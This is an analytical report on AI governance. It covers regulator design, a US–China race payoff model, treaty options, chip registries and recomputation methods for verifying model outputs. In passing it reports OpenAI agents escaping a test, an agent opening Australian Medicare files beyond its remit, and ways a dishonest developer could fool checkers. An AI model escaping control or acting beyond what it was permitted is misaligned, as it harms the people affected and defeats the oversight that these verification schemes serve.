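A single specialist regulator could hire scarce experts, act quickly and receive all incident reports. But it would deal constantly with a handful of developers, recruit from them and rely on them for information, so it might come to see problems as they do, which political scientists call capture. Its mistakes would also affect the whole industry.

If each of ten regulators independently has a 10 per cent chance of missing a particular danger, the chance that all of them miss it is 1 in 10 billion, but the chance that at least one does is about 65 per cent. Having many regulators is therefore safer than having one if any of them can block a dangerous model, but less safe if the model can do widespread damage from whichever industry has the weakest supervision.

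Regulators copy one another, so their mistakes aren't independent. The June draft borrowed much of California's approach, including its high thresholds for catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack a month later fell far below those thresholds. Fiefia calls states "laboratories of democracy", and the draft shows that Congress learns from them, but also how a gap in one state's law could spread to federal law before anyone noticed it.

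Companies complain most about conflicting duties. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association gave the example of laws that require services to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they can collect or keep. He was speaking at a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). A service could check someone's age and delete the evidence, but it might then struggle to prove it had checked. Schruers said such differences between laws are especially expensive for small firms, some of which might leave the strictest states.

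His association, CCIA, estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of what conflicting rules cost. Frontier AI laws apply to only a few large companies, which can afford lawyers.

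A better argument for a national law is that a developer training one model for the whole country will often build it to satisfy the strictest large state. Californian legislators can then end up making rules for Texans, who can't vote them out. But Congress has had years to pass its own law. If it had frozen state laws in 2025 without replacing them, the largest developers would have faced no frontier AI law anywhere in the country. Fiefia objects even to a three-year freeze, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

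Dividing responsibility by subject could avoid some of these problems. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, while states dealt with fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. A specialist regulator could supervise frontier models while existing regulators supervised their use in banks or hospitals. The transfer at the London bank shows the weakness of this plan, because the model, the agent and the bank's invoices together caused the failure. Each company would need a duty to pass on what it knew, including failure rates from its tests, and regulators would need to share incident reports.

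Some arrangements for sharing responsibility already exist. Four British regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, and three financial regulators jointly oversee critical third parties. California's SB 53 lets the state recognise an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents, so that a developer could follow the federal rules instead. This would prevent duplicate reports without lowering the standard, but Congress hasn't yet created such a system.

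An AGI would strengthen the case for a specialist regulator, because banks, hospitals and government departments might all depend on the same system, and their own regulators would otherwise each have to investigate it. But a mistake by the specialist would affect all those institutions. It would be safer if other bodies could still act on their own evidence, as California's attorney general did when he sued OpenAI over attacks that the state's frontier AI law didn't cover.

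## Whether international cooperation can close the gaps

A country's regulators have no authority over a laboratory abroad. Firms in the United States and China build most of the leading models, so every other government depends on rules it doesn't write. Those two countries also depend on each other's rules, because a model trained in one can do harm in the other.

### Why national rails leak

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) argues that domestic regulation is insufficient because people can use many models over the internet from almost anywhere. A criminal could also design a biological weapon with AI in one country and release it in another. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so many more people could use a stolen or published model than could build one.

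Open-weight models are the clearest example of these gaps. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that Chinese developers are releasing more of them, and that they could spread widely through the British economy because they are cheap. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which a home connection of one gigabit per second could download in a little over an hour. If a government found a dangerous flaw the next day, it could forbid banks and hospitals from using the model, but it couldn't get the copies back from criminals.

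Agents can act in other countries without anyone publishing anything. An American company's agent opened the Medicare files in Australia, and Australian officials learned of it only when the company wrote to them. Rules meant to restrict only foreigners can also end up restricting everyone. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes a US government directive of June 2026 that made Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days.

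National rules sometimes spread abroad by themselves. Trager and colleagues cite the EU's data protection law, which influenced company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries, partly because large technology firms wanted to keep their European customers. The EU's AI Act could have a similar effect on companies that sell in Europe. Developers that give their models away have much less reason to comply, and foreign armies have none.

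### A race between two states

Each government also fears that restraint will help its rival. Suppose two states share benefits from AI worth 100. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gets 70 and the other gets 30. Each state that races also adds a risk of accidents, which lowers each state's expected benefit by 5.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 25, B gets 65 |
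| **A races** | A gets 65, B gets 25 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

Each state does better by 15 if it races, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 40 instead of the 50 it would get if neither raced. The two developers deciding whether to test face the same problem, but they could ask their government to bind them both, while the United States and China have no government above them.

A greater fear of accidents can lead states to hold back without a treaty. If each racing state adds expected damage of 25 instead of 5, a state that races alone gets 45, which is less than the 50 it would get if both held back. If its rival races, it gets 5 by holding back and nothing by racing too. Holding back is the better choice for both states once the expected damage per racing state exceeds 20.

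That assumes each state that races adds to the danger. If one racing state is enough to cause the accident, and a second makes it no more likely, a state that expects its rival to race will race too, however frightened it is. It would suffer the accident either way, and racing would at least give it a share of the benefits. In that case, fear prevents a race only if each state also trusts the other to hold back.

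Verification can supply some of that trust. If the expected damage is again 5 and both states agree to hold back, A gets 65 by cheating if B never finds out, but 40 if B finds out early and starts racing too. On average, A then does worse by cheating than by holding back if the chance of discovery is above 60 per cent. If the expected damage is 10, a chance of just over one in three is enough, so states that take accidents more seriously can rely on weaker inspections.

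The numbers are invented, but leaders' beliefs about the real payoffs matter a great deal. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI [superintelligence] wins". If a lone racer took all 100, expected damage would have to exceed 50, rather than 20, for fear alone to stop the race.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular Super Intelligence Dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it's unclear what either side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). This vagueness could matter a lot. OpenAI's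 staff saw an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face attack and decided the run could continue, and an official would probably be even slower to report an ambiguous alert to a rival power.

The channel could be valuable even if neither country slows down. Suppose an agent escaped from an American test and disabled part of China's power grid. Chinese commanders might mistake this for a deliberate attack, and a quick, credible warning could stop them from retaliating. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

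Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

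Without a text, the scope of the understanding is unclear. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing its own target, whereas "major military actions" might not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Compliance would also be hard to check, since an outside observer can't tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation before approving it. In September, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Goldberg reports in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that UN efforts to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons have also suffered a setback.

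Trump went further on 20 November and said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a notable change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody has said what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

### Which international arrangements bind anyone

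Other international efforts involve more countries but have little more force.

| Arrangement | What it does | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Exchanges views and warnings | Nobody, as far as the published terms show |
| Understanding on military decisions | Keeps humans involved | Nobody; there is no written text |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Commits parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | States that ratify it, once enough have done so |
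| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Assess evidence; bring governments together | Nobody |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Shares testing methods | Nobody |
| Britain's proposed accord and convention | Would set common principles | Nobody yet |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in 2024. The United States signed that year, but the convention binds only parties that ratify it. China took no part in the drafting. The convention lets each party decide how to deal with private companies, and it exempts national security. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records the British government's view that the convention creates no new human rights obligations and gives states broad discretion over how to carry it out. A country could probably comply without limiting frontier models.

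The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025. According to Biometric Update, the panel called the escape of OpenAI's agents "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people might lose control of AI. Such judgements could help governments agree about the danger, and the race model suggests that this agreement would be very valuable, but the panel can't compel developers to act. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December, and the next Global Dialogue is due in May 2027.

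Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Commission, launched the network of safety institutes in 2024. China was not among them. The institutes can compare methods and test models together, but most of their access to models depends on developers' goodwill.

Britain hopes to go further when it chairs the G20 in 2027. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament he would seek a "Manchester" accord. Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists its four aims: people must be able to intervene when a system departs from its goals, developers must report risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to evaluate models, and governments should encourage useful applications while limiting misuse. The accord wouldn't stop AI development. The Commons committee is also collecting evidence on how Britain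 could secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027.

The plan needs American and Chinese support. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relaying Politico's reporting, quotes a senior figure familiar with the British discussions who wants something like a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition could share test results and agree on common conditions for selling AI, but it would have no more power than Britain alone to inspect American or Chinese laboratories.

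### American and Chinese objections

The American government objects mainly to giving an international body authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

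Money and security are also among the reasons. Trump said in November that he was open to reasonable rules, but not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because their models are the best defence against attacks using Chinese ones. But Trump also said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". His administration therefore seems to oppose a global regulator more than it opposes shared rules in general.

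China says it wants global rules, but it objects to limits that would hold it back. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi called in October for China and the US to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries opposed the restriction.

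These positions conflict over almost any numerical limit. If both countries froze the size of their training runs today, the United States would keep its lead, and Chinese officials could reasonably see the freeze as a disguised export control. If the limit left China room to catch up, American officials would object. China also risks little by supporting global rules while the United States is blocking them, so Wang's statement is weak evidence of what inspections Beijing would accept.

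### Three designs for a treaty

In 2023 three founders of OpenAI, including its chief executive Sam Altman, proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites to check that states haven't diverted declared uranium or plutonium to weapons. The UN Secretary-General supported the idea, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says interest in a single institution faded within a year. It predicts a "regime complex" instead, with many overlapping bodies that have different members and purposes. Such a system is easier to start, but it can leave gaps, and a government that dislikes one body's rules can turn to another.

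A more basic problem with the nuclear model is that the IAEA's strictest routine inspections apply to countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. An AI treaty would need its strictest inspections in the countries that lead AI development. The IAEA also refers serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto enforcement.

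Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries instead. A new International AI Organization would judge whether each country's regulator enforced agreed minimum standards. National officials would deal with the companies, so laboratories wouldn't have to admit foreign inspectors. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Countries with few experts could ask the organisation to monitor firms for them.

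Aviation already works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national regulators but can't ground aircraft. If American officials find that a country falls short of the organization's standards, they can bar that country's airlines from the United States, and China and the EU have related rules. In shipping, ports can similarly detain or turn away ships from countries that don't comply.

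A government that punishes a violator normally bears a burden that others avoid. Trager and colleagues would reduce this problem by making the trade rules a condition of certification, so a country that failed to enforce them could lose its own market access. In the payoff table, a state gains 15 by racing, so losing trade worth more than 15 would remove the incentive to race. Trager and colleagues also cite a study that found treaties with a trade component are much more likely to have their intended effects.

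The threat would work well against a small country but would be much less credible against the United States, because Britain or Japan would have to give up American software, cloud services and probably chips to carry it out. Customs officers would also struggle to recognise the goods. Code written with an uncertified model looks like any other code, and although developers can mark digital products to show their origin, a cheat would leave the mark off. Two of the report's writers worked for Microsoft. The company might prefer a single set of minimum standards, but the scheme would also expose it to trade restrictions if the United States did not meet them. The proposal covers only civilian AI.

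In a framework convention, states first agree on aims, regular meetings and a way to add binding protocols later. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer contained few firm duties, but two years later the Montreal Protocol limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and restricted trade with countries outside the agreement. Every UN member has since joined the protocol. The 1992 climate convention also led to later agreements, but global emissions continued to rise.

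AI resembles both ozone-destroying chemicals and fossil fuels. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, just as a few made most of the chemicals. But the chemical companies could sell substitutes, while a country that gave up frontier AI might have nothing equally profitable to replace it, which makes AI more like fossil fuels.

| | Inspectorate | Certification | Framework convention |
|---|---|---|---|
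| Who checks whom | International inspectors check companies and data centres | International auditors check national regulators | States report on themselves until a protocol adds more |
| Who enforces | A higher body, such as the Security Council | Other states, through trade | Nobody at first |
| Main weakness | Leading states must open their most secret sites and could veto penalties | Punishing the United States or China would badly hurt the punishers | It may never get beyond principles |

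Given the American objections, a framework convention looks the most achievable option. Certification looks the most promising way to spread standards once Washington and Beijing have accepted them, but neither approach would make the two governments do so. The Carnegie writers think formal treaties will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, and Al Bayan notes that a new model can take months while a treaty takes longer. Trager and colleagues suggest agreeing on the structure within six months of a summit and leaving the detailed standards until later, with a small group of states starting first if necessary.

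### Counting chips and watching data centres

Any limit on training would need inspectors who could detect a serious breach. The simplest starting point is a record of who owns the advanced chips. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a registry in which each chip has a unique number. Chipmakers would report each sale, owners would report each transfer, and inspectors would ask to see particular chips.

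Inspectors looking for secret training have an easier job than people who test models, because a dangerous fault may appear in only one run in a million, while training a frontier model takes many chips. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and moved 100,000 of them to a hidden site, where they could reach Aguirre's proposed training cap in about four months. If inspectors ask to see 29 registered chips at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that the country can't show them. If the country had moved only 10,000, inspectors would need to ask for about 300 to have the same chance, but the hidden chips would take more than three years to reach the cap.

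A registry that relied on American and Taiwanese chipmakers would miss more chips as China's own production grew, unless China reported its chips too. Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of the American chips they are allowed to buy while they try to build their own supply, though he thinks they are many years behind.

Site inspection could find some of the missing chips. A cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 70 megawatts before cooling, so it needs a large power connection and gives off a lot of heat that satellites may detect. But a legal data centre looks the same from outside, and even an inspector in the building can't see whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

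Officials would therefore have to monitor the work itself. A developer could declare each large computing job, and inspectors could compare the total with the chips' capacity. A cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations a second could complete about 2.6 × 10²⁶ in 30 days. If the declared jobs added up to 1.5 × 10²⁶, the developer would have to explain the rest. Chips often wait for data and rarely reach full speed, which would account for some of the gap, but a dishonest developer could hide training in the time it reported as idle. Chips that recorded their own activity would make this harder, if inspectors could trust the records.

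The declarations could also be false. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed in 2023 that developers save snapshots of a model during training and record how they trained it. Inspectors could start from one snapshot, repeat a short stretch of the training and see whether they reached the next snapshot. If one declared job in ten were fake, 29 random checks would again have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one fake job.

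### Recomputing work that never matches exactly

Recomputation is not straightforward because the same calculation does not always give the same result. Rounding differs between chips and batches, so an honest developer's work may not match the inspector's copy. Demanding an exact match would fail honest developers, but allowing any difference would let dishonest ones pass.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) offers a solution for the text that a model produces. It is meant for customers who want to know whether a company is running the model it advertises. The company states which model, settings and random seed it used. The checker then runs the prompt and the company's answer through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the copy would have chosen at each position. This is faster than generating the answer again because the copy can process all the tokens at once.

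Most modern software samples by adding some random noise to each token's score and taking the token with the highest total:

total = score + temperature × noise

The seed fixes the noise, so the company and the checker add the same amounts to their scores. Any difference between their totals must come from the scores. For each token, the checker measures the gap between the highest total and the total of the token the company reported. Suppose the checker's totals are 7.31 for "Queens", 7.30 for "New York City" and 3.90 for "Boston". If the company reported "Queens", the gap is zero. If it reported "New York City", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it reported "Boston", the gap is 3.41, which suggests that the company did something else.

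A single token is weak evidence, so the checker averages the gaps over many tokens, capping each gap so that one odd result can't dominate. It then compares the average with results from machines known to be run honestly. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. But if each token had an independent 98 per cent chance of matching, only about one in 430 honestly generated 300-token answers would match throughout, so an inspector who required perfect matches would reject almost all of them.

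With the tolerance, the method was very accurate in some tests. In one, it was used to detect companies that had secretly stored the model's parameters at much lower precision, which saves money and slightly changes the scores. Given 300 tokens from an honest company and 300 from a cheat, the method gave the cheat the higher average gap more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A second version, which compares compressed records of the model's internal activity, did as well with only two tokens. But these records show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it, so a cheat could run the declared model over text from another source.

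Small changes were harder to detect when honest companies used different chips. In one model, the researchers had trouble noticing a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, because normal differences between two types of Nvidia chip widened the range of results that the checker had to accept. This would complicate a treaty between the United States and China, which increasingly use different hardware. Inspectors could avoid the problem by requiring samples from one type of chip, running the deterministic routines that made Thinking Machines Lab's answers identical. Honest results would then match exactly, but developers would have to accept slower computing and rivals would have to agree on the chip.

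False alarms matter more between governments than between a company and its customers. If a check wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest samples, inspectors who examine 10,000 honest samples a year will flag about 100 of them. A treaty would need a private procedure for repeating a check before anyone made an accusation. Repetition would remove errors caused by chance, but not those caused by an unusual machine that the inspectors hadn't allowed for.

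The checker also needs a copy of the model, which no leading laboratory would willingly give to a foreign government. Cryptographers can prove that a computation was correct without revealing the model, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a small model. At that speed, a proof for 300 tokens would take about nine days. Inspectors might instead repeat the computation in a sealed facility that both countries had examined, and take away only the result.

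Training is even harder to check. Karvonen and colleagues test finished models as they run, but most treaty limits would apply to building them. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so rounding differences can accumulate over thousands of steps. Inspectors would have to check short stretches of training between saved snapshots and learn how much the results differ when the same stretch is repeated honestly. An AGI that kept learning after its release would need these checks for as long as it ran, because its parameters would keep changing.

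Even perfect recomputation would show only that a developer had done the work it declared. A state could register every chip, stay below every limit and pass every check, and still have a model that breaks into other countries' computers once in a million runs.
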